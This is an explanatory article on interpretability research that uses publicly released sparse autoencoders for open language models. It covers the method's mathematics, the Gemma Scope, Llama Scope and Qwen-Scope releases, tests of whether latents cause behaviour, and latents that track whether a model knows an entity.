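# Discoveries about language model behaviour made with publicly released sparse autoencoders

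## What is a released sparse autoencoder, and what would count as a discovery made with one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few items from a long, fixed list. Researchers train SAEs on language models because the raw activity is hard to interpret. It consists of thousands of numbers for every word, and each number usually responds to many unrelated things. The items on an SAE's list are often easier to interpret. For example, one may be active almost only on Chinese text, and another on descriptions of email scams. Since 2024, several laboratories have published large collections of trained SAEs for openly available language models. Outside researchers have used them to propose explanations of why models invent facts, decline requests, comply with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety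 training) and reason step by step.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and part from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at a given token and layer is the model's activation there. Later layers depend on earlier ones only through this stream, so an edit at one layer can alter everything computed after it.

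A base model has only been through pretraining, on very large amounts of text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to follow instructions. Chat models are mainly the ones that decline harmful requests, but most of the early released SAEs were trained on base models.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation for why the raw numbers are so hard to interpret, the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents far more features than it has neurons by placing them along overlapping directions in the same space. If this is right, the meaningful units are directions, and some method is needed to find them.

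### How a sparse autoencoder works

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define an SAE by an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$, with $n$ numbers, into a much longer list $f(x)$ with $M$ numbers:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each entry of this list is a latent. For each one, the encoder multiplies the activation by a learned set of weights and adds a learned constant, which gives a provisional score $z$. The function $\sigma$ then decides which scores survive. In Gemma Scope it is the JumpReLU:

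$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \cdot H(z-\theta)$$

Here $H$ equals 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each latent. With a threshold of 2, a score of 1.9 becomes 0 while a score of 2.1 stays 2.1. Some other suites use a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero.

The decoder rebuilds the activation from the latents that remain:

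$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j$$

Every latent $j$ has a fixed decoder direction $d_j$, a vector of the same length as the activation, and contributes that direction multiplied by its own value. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term is the number of nonzero latents multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter descriptions of each activation but worse reconstructions. One published SAE for Qwen3-8B describes the 4,096 numbers in each token's activation using at most 50 of its 65,536 latents.

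An SAE is trained without concept labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a latent is active and proposes a label, such as "Chinese text", which is a hypothesis about the latent. Lieberum and colleagues therefore use "latent" for the unit the SAE has learned and "feature" for the concept that the model may represent.

The reconstruction is also incomplete. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured 44 released SAEs on Wikipedia text. One of them, a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 6 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, had about 38 latents active per token and left about 23% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Features in that remainder have no latent, so failing to find a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

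Once a researcher has picked a latent, two basic edits are available. Steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the residual stream $h$ while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,d_j$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model along the direction and a negative one pushes it the opposite way. In the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a Qwen3 model answering an English prompt switched to Chinese partway through. The team ranked the latents active on the faulty reply, found a Chinese-language one, number 6159, and suppressed it during generation. The reply then stayed in English. Activating another latent, number 36398, made the model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical style.

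Ablation in its narrow form sets one latent to zero, which subtracts $f_j(x)\,d_j$ from the stream at one place. Broader ablation deletes the whole component along a direction at every layer and token, or changes the weights so that no layer can write along it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) compared the two forms on the same 100 prompts, using a direction linked to refusal that was found without an SAE. Zeroing the direction at one layer and token lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, compared with 45 when it was deleted everywhere.

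### The main releases

Outside researchers depend on published SAEs because training a full set takes a lot of computation and storage. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind used more than a fifth of the computation that went into GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Four large suites of SAEs now cover much of the field.

| Suite | Date | Language models | Base or chat | Latents per SAE (K = 1,024) |
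|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Base, plus a few for the 9B chat model | 16K to 1,024K |
| Llama Scope | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 32K and 128K |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Both | 16K to about 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B | 32K to 128K |

Gemma Scope's main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity. Every layer of the 2B and 9B models has separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, but only three layers of the 27B model are covered. Llama Scope, from a team at Fudan University, has 256 SAEs on the layers and sublayers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

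Many studies apply a base model's SAE to the chat model fine-tuned from it. Lieberum and colleagues tested whether this works by inserting SAE reconstructions into the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. SAEs trained on the base model damaged the chat model's predictions almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model itself, though they compared less well on raw reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat training mostly re-weights features the base model already had and adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, a base model's SAE could miss the features that matter most for studying refusal.

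Gemma Scope 2 fills much of this gap. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, made a chat counterpart for every base SAE in the suite by continuing its training on conversations in which Gemma 3 chat models answered real users' prompts. The suite also includes transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but takes the input of an MLP and reproduces its output, so it describes a step of computation rather than a state. This makes it easier to trace how latents in one layer affect latents in another. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of 19 December, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though it still hopes the tools will be useful to others.

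Qwen-Scope followed in May 2026 with SAEs for the residual stream only, at every layer of its seven models. In June, a paper by He and colleagues, also at Alibaba, described a companion set for the chat versions of three smaller Qwen3 models. That set covers attention and MLP outputs for two of the three. The researchers promised to release the weights within months, so at that point outsiders could read about the latents but not test them.

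Smaller contributions come from companies and individuals. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* extended public coverage to a much larger chat model. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts public SAEs, also lists some for OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. David Chanin's set for Gemma 4 appeared there in June 2026.

### What publication changes

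Each latent in a released sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be identified by the language model, the layer, the place within the layer, the particular SAE and the latent's number. Latent 11898 in a particular layer-15 Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B is the same for everyone who downloads it, but the number 11898 refers to a different latent in a wider or sparser SAE for the same layer.

Checking a discovery made with a released SAE takes little equipment. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page gives a few lines of code that load an SAE from a release name and an identifier. Neuronpedia has a page for each latent. The page for latent 26599 at layer 11 of gpt-oss-20b, for example, has a section for machine-written explanations, and lists the most similar latents and the output tokens that the latent makes less likely. The licences also permit reuse. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features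 in Language Models?* (2026) used Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 under a Creative Commons licence and Llama Scope under an Apache licence.

Other groups could not directly check claims made with earlier large SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues point out that some of the best-known ones were trained on proprietary models. Other groups could look for a similar feature in their own models, but failing to find it would not disprove the original claim.

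### Four claims about a latent

Researchers who report an interesting latent can mean quite different things by it. Che and Li separate four claims: association, control, sufficiency and use.

Association means that the latent tracks a concept. To test this for a latent labelled "Chinese text", a researcher runs new Chinese and English sentences through the model and checks that the latent is active on the Chinese ones. The sentences have to be new because a dictionary contains tens of thousands of latents, and some will fit any small sample by luck. A common score is the AUROC, which is 0.5 if the latent separates the two groups no better than chance and 1.0 if it separates them perfectly. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the latent affects the model's output.

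Control means that changing the latent changes behaviour. He and colleagues steered the chat version of Qwen3-4B with latent 6848 at layer 19, which they chose because it was active on a refusal. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, refusals rose from 68.5% to 95% for unsafe prompts and from 3% to 52% for safe ones. Steering with a randomly chosen latent cut refusals of unsafe prompts to 2%, which they attributed to general disruption of the model. When they steered more strongly with latent 6848, refusals fell to near zero. The latent gives some control over refusal, but the effect depends on the steering strength.

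Che and Li object to inferring a mechanism from a steering result mainly because of that dependence. Every latent has a natural range, the values it takes on ordinary, unedited text. A large push can move it far outside that range and trigger computations that the model does not normally perform.

Sufficiency means that the latent's ordinary values are enough to produce the behaviour. Che and Li test it by interchange, with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. After "The nurse" a model should prefer "is", and after "The nurses" it should prefer "are". Write $P$ for the average strength of the model's preference for the singular verb, with two labels: the first names the sentence that the model reads, the second the sentence that supplies the values of the latents under test. $P_{\text{pl,sg}}$, for example, is the preference on plural sentences whose latents carry singular values.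 Installing the singular values into the plural sentence then gives a score:

$$\text{installation score} = \frac{P_{\text{pl,sg}} - P_{\text{pl,pl}}}{P_{\text{sg,sg}} - P_{\text{pl,pl}}}$$

The denominator is the ordinary difference in preference between the two sentences, so a score of 1 means that the transplanted values reproduce the whole difference. Che and Li applied the test to 147 latents in Pythia-70M, a very small model. Samuel Marks and colleagues had annotated these latents as responsible for this kind of agreement. The set scored 0.95 on 232 pairs built from new nouns.

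Use means that the model relies on the latent when nobody interferes. One test runs the interchange backwards and copies the plural values into the singular sentence:

$$\text{removal score} = \frac{P_{\text{sg,sg}} - P_{\text{sg,pl}}}{P_{\text{sg,sg}} - P_{\text{pl,pl}}}$$

For the agreement latents this was also 0.95, so nearly all of the preference disappeared. In another test, downstream rescue, researchers damage the behaviour by making an edit early in the model, then restore only the chosen latents to their natural values later in the model. Restoring the agreement latents undid 88% of the damage.

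Testing whether a latent is sufficient to produce an answer can give a different result from testing whether the model uses it. If a model has two routes to the same answer, installing one may be enough to produce it, but removing that one changes little because the other still works. If the answer requires two things together, removing either prevents it, but installing only one does not produce it. A small effect from removal is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a latent. Any of the four claims can be a discovery if the evidence supports that claim rather than a related one.

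### Kinds of later check

The most direct check is to put the same numbered latent through a new test. In 2025 Javier Ferrando and colleagues published two latents linked to whether Gemma 2 recognises a person, film, city or song. Che and Li downloaded the same two and tested what happens at the values they naturally take. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports a broader test, using latents from dictionaries on Neuronpedia for six language models. A negative result counts against a particular latent, but the model may still represent the concept in some other form.

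Researchers can examine that possibility by studying the behaviour without an SAE. They might take the average activation on questions about known people, subtract the average on questions about unknown people, and use the difference as a direction. This is called a dense direction because it need not break down into a few latents. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. If a dense direction passes the tests that a latent fails, the idea behind the finding may be right even though the SAE's dictionary represents it poorly. If both pass, the finding no longer depends on the peculiarities of one SAE.

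Repeating an experiment on another model or with another dictionary tests whether a finding holds more widely. Caio Vicentino, for instance, tried steering and ablation with entity latents on a Qwen model in 2026. Success is strong evidence that it does, because latent numbers do not carry over and researchers have to search for the relevant latents again. Failure is harder to interpret, because the other model may work differently or its dictionary may have split the concept among several latents. Dictionaries trained on the same activations from different random starting points do not always contain the same latents. Gemma Scope 2 includes some repeat training runs, so outsiders can study this directly.

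Authors often replicate their own work, as Ferrando and colleagues did when they looked for entity latents in Llama 3.1 8B as well as Gemma. This helps rule out a result that holds in only one model, but it is less likely to catch mistakes in the prompts, labels or scoring, because these usually stay the same. An independent check, in the stricter sense, needs either different researchers or a method that doesn't use the SAE.

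It also matters whether an SAE was published before or after researchers used it to make a finding. Gemma Scope existed before most of the questions it has been used to study, so the researchers using its latents played no part in training it. Some groups instead train SAEs for their own purposes and publish them afterwards. Goodfire used its SAEs in its commercial interface, Ember, before releasing them publicly. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) also relied on newly trained SAEs for two Qwen3 models, with 26,624 latents for the larger. Researchers who train their own SAEs choose the training text, dictionary size and sparsity, and may already have a behaviour in mind when they do. Findings made this way are marked below, because outsiders could test them only once the weights were public.

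## How do researchers get from thousands of latents to a claimed mechanism?

Researchers usually start with a behaviour and look for latents associated with it. They run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour, score every latent by how differently it responds to the two sets, and edit the highest-scoring few to see what changes. For example, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) followed these steps in *Do I Know This Entity?* to find latents for known and unknown people, films, cities and songs.

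### Two sets of prompts and one token

Ideally the two sets differ only in the property under study. Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Gemma 2 for facts about each. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Some labels will be wrong, since a model can guess a fact correctly. The researchers used half of the entities to search for latents, 10% to choose settings, and 40% for testing.

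Anything else that separates the two sets will also produce high-scoring latents. Famous names are more common in text than obscure ones, so a latent that tracks how common a name is might score highly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* raises the same problem for comparisons between step-by-step reasoning and direct answers. Reasoning texts contain more words like "Wait" and "But", and a latent for one of those words can be mistaken for a reasoning latent until someone inserts the word into other text.

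One way to rule out latents that track irrelevant details is to vary those details on purpose. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They used eight datasets, two Gemma 3 chat models and Gemma Scope 2, and presented the questions in three formats with the answers in several orders. They then checked whether each latent depended on the format, the answer's letter, the order of the answers, or the topic and length of the text. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed these checks and also had enough data and consistent results.

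Researchers also have to choose which token to read the latents from. Ferrando and colleagues read the last token of the entity's name, where earlier studies had found that models gather information about the entity. To look for signs that an answer would be wrong, they read a token between the question and the answer. The reasoning study took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. This makes long and short texts easier to compare, but a latent active on a single word can score as high as one active throughout.

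### Scoring every latent

Ferrando and colleagues scored a latent by the difference in how often it was active on the two sets. If latent $j$ is active on a fraction $p_j^{\text{unknown}}$ of unknown entities and $p_j^{\text{known}}$ of known ones, its score for detecting unknown entities is

$$s_j = p_j^{\text{unknown}} - p_j^{\text{known}}$$

A score of 1 means that the latent is active on every unknown entity and no known one. To find latents that work for all four types of entity, they computed the score separately for each type $t$ and ranked latents by the lowest of the four:

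$$s_j^{\min} = \min_t\, s_j^{(t)}$$

The numbers below are invented, with 100 entities in each group and only two types.

| Invented latent | Active on unknown / known athletes | Athlete score | Active on unknown / known films | Film score | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 5 | 0.85 | 60 / 25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| B | 70 / 10 | 0.60 | 68 / 13 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Latent A is much better than latent B at picking out unknown athletes, but B ranks higher because its worst result is better. A might be specific to obscure athletes, while B is a better candidate for a general mechanism. Ranking latents by their worst result therefore suits a search for a general mechanism, though it would miss the relevant latents in a model that used separate ones for athletes and films.

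Firing rates ignore how strongly a latent is active. A latent that is active on every prompt scores zero even if its value is always twice as high on one set. For their search for signs of wrong answers, Ferrando and colleagues therefore used a t-statistic, which compares the average values $\bar a$ on two sets, A and B, relative to the uncertainty in those averages:

$$t_j = \frac{\bar a_j^{A} - \bar a_j^{B}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(s_j^{A})^2}{n_A} + \dfrac{(s_j^{B})^2}{n_B}}}$$

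Here $s$ is the standard deviation within a set and $n$ is the number of prompts in it. The reasoning study used Cohen's $d$, which divides the same difference by the typical spread of individual values:

$$d_j^{\text{Cohen}} = \frac{\bar a_j^{A} - \bar a_j^{B}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_A-1)(s_j^{A})^2 + (n_B-1)(s_j^{B})^2}{n_A+n_B-2}}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a latent averages 6 on wrong answers and 4 on right ones, with a standard deviation of 5 in both sets. Cohen's $d$ is 0.4 regardless of the number of prompts, but the t-statistic is about 2.8 with 100 prompts in each set and about 28 with 10,000. A huge t-statistic can therefore accompany a modest difference. When the two sets are the same size, however, both scores rank the latents in the same order.

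All of these scores measure association. Even the Gemma Scope dictionaries with only 16,384 latents per layer have 425,984 across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, so the top-scoring latent's score will probably be partly luck. That latent should be judged by its score on prompts held back for testing.

### Discarding common latents and reading the rest

Some latents are active on many kinds of text and happen to be more active on one of the two sets. Ferrando and colleagues removed any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of ordinary text. This filter makes the remaining latents more likely to be specific to entities, but it could also remove a latent that the model uses for entities and many other things.

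The researcher then labels the remaining latents from their top examples, the texts on which they are most active. Reading these can quickly expose a bad candidate, for example if every top example contains the same word. But the top examples are a small and extreme sample, and a short label can leave out a lot. In GPT-2 Small, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* identified latents that respond almost entirely to one word. Neuronpedia's machine-written explanations contained that word for only 64% of these latents.

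Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that even an accurate description based on a latent's top examples covers only when the latent is active, not what its decoder direction does to later layers. For instance, a latent might be active on people's names but mainly affect which earlier words a later layer attends to.

### Edits and random latents

Next come the edits. Ferrando and colleagues added the decoder direction of their best latents to the chat model's activations at the end of the entity's name and the tokens after the question. They chose the strength on the validation entities and ended up with pushes about twice as long as the residual-stream vector itself. In a separate test, they removed the direction from the weights. With $d$ scaled to length 1, each row $w$ of every matrix that writes to the residual stream becomes

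$$w' = w - (w \cdot d)\,d$$

so that no layer can write anything along $d$. If declining to answer then becomes rarer, the direction matters for it, although the edit removes everything else that the model wrote along that direction too.

A push of that size could disrupt a model whatever its direction. Ferrando and colleagues therefore repeated the steering with ten random latents, at the same layer and strength. If the chosen latent changes refusals much more than the random ones do, general damage is a poor explanation. The comparison doesn't address Che and Li's objection about the natural range, because the random latents were steered with the same outsized strength.

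Ablation needs a stricter control than a random sample of latents, because most latents are zero on most inputs. Setting a zero to zero changes nothing, so almost any active latent will look important by comparison. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives a good example of a stricter control. The study ablated 26 latents in Llama 3.3 70B associated with the model correcting itself after being steered off course. It also ablated three random sets of 26 latents that were active about as often and as strongly, using the same prompts and random seeds. Self-correction fell when the chosen latents were ablated and, if anything, rose slightly when the random ones were.

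A latent's average effect can hide differences between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the same steering direction can have opposite effects on different prompts, and argues that researchers should measure how consistent a latent's effects are. Steering can also cause unintended changes. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) found that properties of a latent, such as how its decoder direction lies relative to others, help predict its side effects before anyone intervenes on it.

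### Following the effect through the model

Editing a latent and seeing the answer change shows that the latent can influence the answer, but a mechanism also needs the steps in between. Researchers often look for these steps with activation patching, in which they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and measure how much the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues used this method to locate the attention units, called heads, that carry facts from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. They then steered with their latents, measured how strongly these heads attended to the name, and compared the result with steering along a random direction.

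Exact patching takes a separate run of the model for each component and prompt. *AtP* (2024) points out that a state-of-the-art model can have billions of components to test. Attribution patching replaces all of those runs with one estimate based on calculus. Let $m$ be the output of interest, such as the difference between the model's scores for two answers. If an edit would change latent $j$ from $f_j$ to $f_j'$, the estimated effect is the size of the change multiplied by the slope of $m$:

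$$\hat\Delta_j = (f_j' - f_j)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j} = d_j \cdot \nabla_h m$$

The gradient $\nabla_h m$ measures how much $m$ changes when each number in the residual stream changes slightly. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) explains that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every component's effect for a pair of prompts.

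Suppose a latent has a value of 8 and the slope of $m$ with respect to it is 0.25. Setting the latent to zero should change $m$ by −2. But the slope is only reliable near 8. If $m$ stops responding once the latent falls below 6, the true change is −0.5.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) shows that most of the error comes from this kind of curvature, and corrects for it with one further calculation. The errors can also be concentrated in a few places. In GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the error to four components. It makes sense to test such components exactly. Another remedy is to average the slope over several points between the two values, as *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) did for SAE latents with ten points between zero and the observed value:

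$$\hat\Delta_j = (f_j'-f_j)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}\right|_{f_j' + \frac{k}{K}(f_j - f_j')}$$

Even from a perfect estimate, researchers learn only what the edit would have done, not whether the edit was a fair test of the claim.

### Does a high discovery score predict the effect of an edit?

The procedure assumes that the highest-scoring latents are good ones to edit. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a mathematical reason to doubt this. Suppose two directions always have the same value on ordinary prompts, but later layers use only the second. Any score computed from unedited runs will then be the same for both, even though only edits to the second change the output.

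They then tested how much this matters on eleven tasks, ranging from naming capitals to simple arithmetic, using released SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure the effects of editing them. In one example, chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the latent that their discovery method ranked first barely changed that probability. Zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large.

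Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether ablating a single latent would make the answer more or less likely. One used the gradient, as in attribution patching. The other used a linear probe, which predicts the output from the latent's direction at the final token. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because predictions of no change counted as errors, and it predicted no change for the many latents that were never active at the final token. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly fixed this problem but still overstated the effects.

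The gradient also picked better latents. Guo and colleagues used each method to choose up to ten per task, then ablated them on new prompts. In every combination of model and task, the sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. In most combinations, they also had larger effects than sets chosen by difference in average activation, the simplest contrast score. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the gradient uses the model's response to the edit and the other scores don't. The gradient's forecasts held up for pushes as large as a latent's highest observed value, but at five times that size most were off by more than half. Ferrando and colleagues also steered with large strengths, so a gradient might not have forecast their results.

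Nourbakhsh and colleagues found a similar gap for wrong answers. Classifiers using up to 1,000 latents at the final token distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715, so the activations carry information about errors. They then kept 55 latents that passed the checks on format and topic and whose decoder directions also pointed towards right or wrong answers, and edited each one on up to ten test prompts per setting. Editing these latents in the question or the answer options moved the model's preference between the correct answer and its closest rival by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random active latents. The edits corrected 0.189% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for the random latents.

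That advantage is real but tiny in practice, since the edits fixed 35 answers and broke 36. The final token is where researchers usually read a model's decision, and it supplied more of the shortlisted latents than any other position. But the selected latents did worse there than random ones, with an average shift of 0.154 against 0.237.

Selection by contrast does better in some other settings. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) took the 300 latents with the highest contrast scores for refusal in each of several models and dictionaries, then kept only those with at least a small effect on the output. In one case only 75 remained, but for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B all 300 did. The threshold was low, so this shows that the remaining latents had some effect, but not that they were ranked correctly.

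Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested how well four common scores rank latents for steering. They took the top 100 latents under each score and replaced the lower 50 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Over 32 draws, some of the partly random sets steered Gemma 2 2B better than the original 100. With that many draws, a few sets would probably do better by chance, so this is weak evidence against the scores. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to SAEs often splitting a concept among several similar latents, some of which score poorly. Adding close neighbours of the top latents improved steering in all their comparisons, though often by only about a percentage point.

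### Does a readable description predict it?

A description based on top examples has a similar weakness. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) compared what latents respond to with what they make the model write. They sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens the latent most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent on a neutral prompt raises the probability of the listed tokens.

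Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in early layers and output scores were high in late ones, while latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Latent 9508 at layer 8 clearly detects the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strong steering with it produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Latent 8827 at layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it moved a sentence fluently towards someone's hair.

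Arad and colleagues report that steering improves two to three times if researchers first drop latents with low output scores. Removing random latents instead made no significant difference. The size of the gain depends on the baseline. On a standard steering benchmark for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, their best filter scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, roughly three times the benchmark's published SAE results. Their own unfiltered runs scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering itself multiplied the score by about 1.9 and 1.2.

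Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether SAEs with more readable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs of their own on three language models, covering five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored readability by having a language model describe a latent from some examples, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate the latent. They scored steering by having a language model judge whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

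They compared the SAEs two at a time and counted how often the more readable one also steered better. The two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, which gives a Kendall's $\tau_b$ of 0.298, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The link was stronger, at 0.54, among the 15 SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, which is close to the sparsity of many released dictionaries. There was no clear link among the least sparse SAEs.

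Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% compared with selecting by output score. They say the link between readability and steering disappears after this selection ($\tau_b$ = −0.07). However, that figure compares readability with the percentage improvement from selection, so it does not show that readable SAEs stop being better at steering. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it does not show whether, within one dictionary, the latent with the clearer description is the better one to edit.

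The July 2026 study of single-token latents comes closer to that, because a latent for one word can be described about as clearly as any latent can. The study covered seven combinations of model and dictionary at every available layer, for a total of 208 layers. It looked for latents tied to a word by finding decoder directions close to the vector the model uses to represent that word. It then deleted each latent wherever that latent was active in 4,096 passages of web text, and compared the damage with that from deleting other latents of similar strength.

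In 178 of the 208 layers, deleting the latent lowered the model's score for its word significantly more than deleting a control did. This is partly because the latents were selected for resembling a word's vector, and such directions are likely to affect that word. But the result held in eight of nine settings when the controls resembled word vectors equally closely. The effects were often small. Only 13% of latents for ordinary nouns, the largest group, changed their word's score by more than 0.1 (a change of 0.1 alters the word's odds by about a tenth). For numbers and digits, 58% did. Deletions in late layers mostly changed the output directly, while those in early layers disrupted the layers that followed.

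Liu and Deng had more success with descriptions that come from the decoder. They picked latents whose decoder directions favour a tight group of related tokens, such as "trust" and "distrust", and zeroed 100 per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each latent with a control that was active at the same token and edited by the same amount. The chosen latent had the larger effect on its favoured token in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The token's score typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. They ran each test on the prompt where the latent was most active, so effects on ordinary text are probably smaller. Only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma 2 dictionaries favour such a group of tokens.

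## Do language models register whether they know a person, film or song?

A chat model asked about an obscure person may decline to answer or may make something up. Its response could depend on whether it has some internal signal that it lacks the facts. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) asked whether they could measure a model's knowledge of an entity from its internal activity alone, before it writes anything. Their probes had some success, but a probe can use information in the activations that the model itself never uses.

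Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal among Gemma Scope's latents and then edited it. They found one latent that is mostly active on names Gemma 2 can recall facts about, and another that is mostly active on names it can't. Two of the four authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on Gemma Scope, so the discovery was not made entirely by outsiders. Neither worked on Llama Scope, which the team used to repeat the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

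### Sorting names by what the model can recall

The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, along with several facts about each. The facts included the director, release date and cast for films, and the country, population and coordinates for cities. The researchers turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had the model complete it. They checked the completions using approximate text matching, then labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got none right.

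The labels therefore reflect what the model could recall rather than how famous the entity is. But a city's name often suggests its country, and most songs belong to one of a few genres, so the cities and songs labelled "known" probably include some for which the model guessed correctly.

The researchers then ranked latents by how well they separated known from unknown names in whichever of the four categories they handled worst. The best scores rose through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and levelled off. The worst-category score also rose towards the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that early layers contain weaker, more specialised latents and that general ones appear later. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino later found a similar peak in the middle layers of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

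The two latents chosen for Gemma 2 2B are number 7957 at layer 13, for known entities, and number 11898 at layer 15, for unknown ones. A small change to a name can change which one is active. The known-entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-entity latent on "Michael Joordan". The same happens with the film "12 Angry Men" and the invented "20 Angry Men", and with the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" and a nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

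The team tested whether the latents work beyond the four categories by having a language model write sentences about companies, apps, museums and scientists, and about made-up things such as "Quixium alloy". They took the results as a sign that the latents are very general, but they gave only examples and did not count how often the latents were right or wrong.

### Known, or merely familiar?

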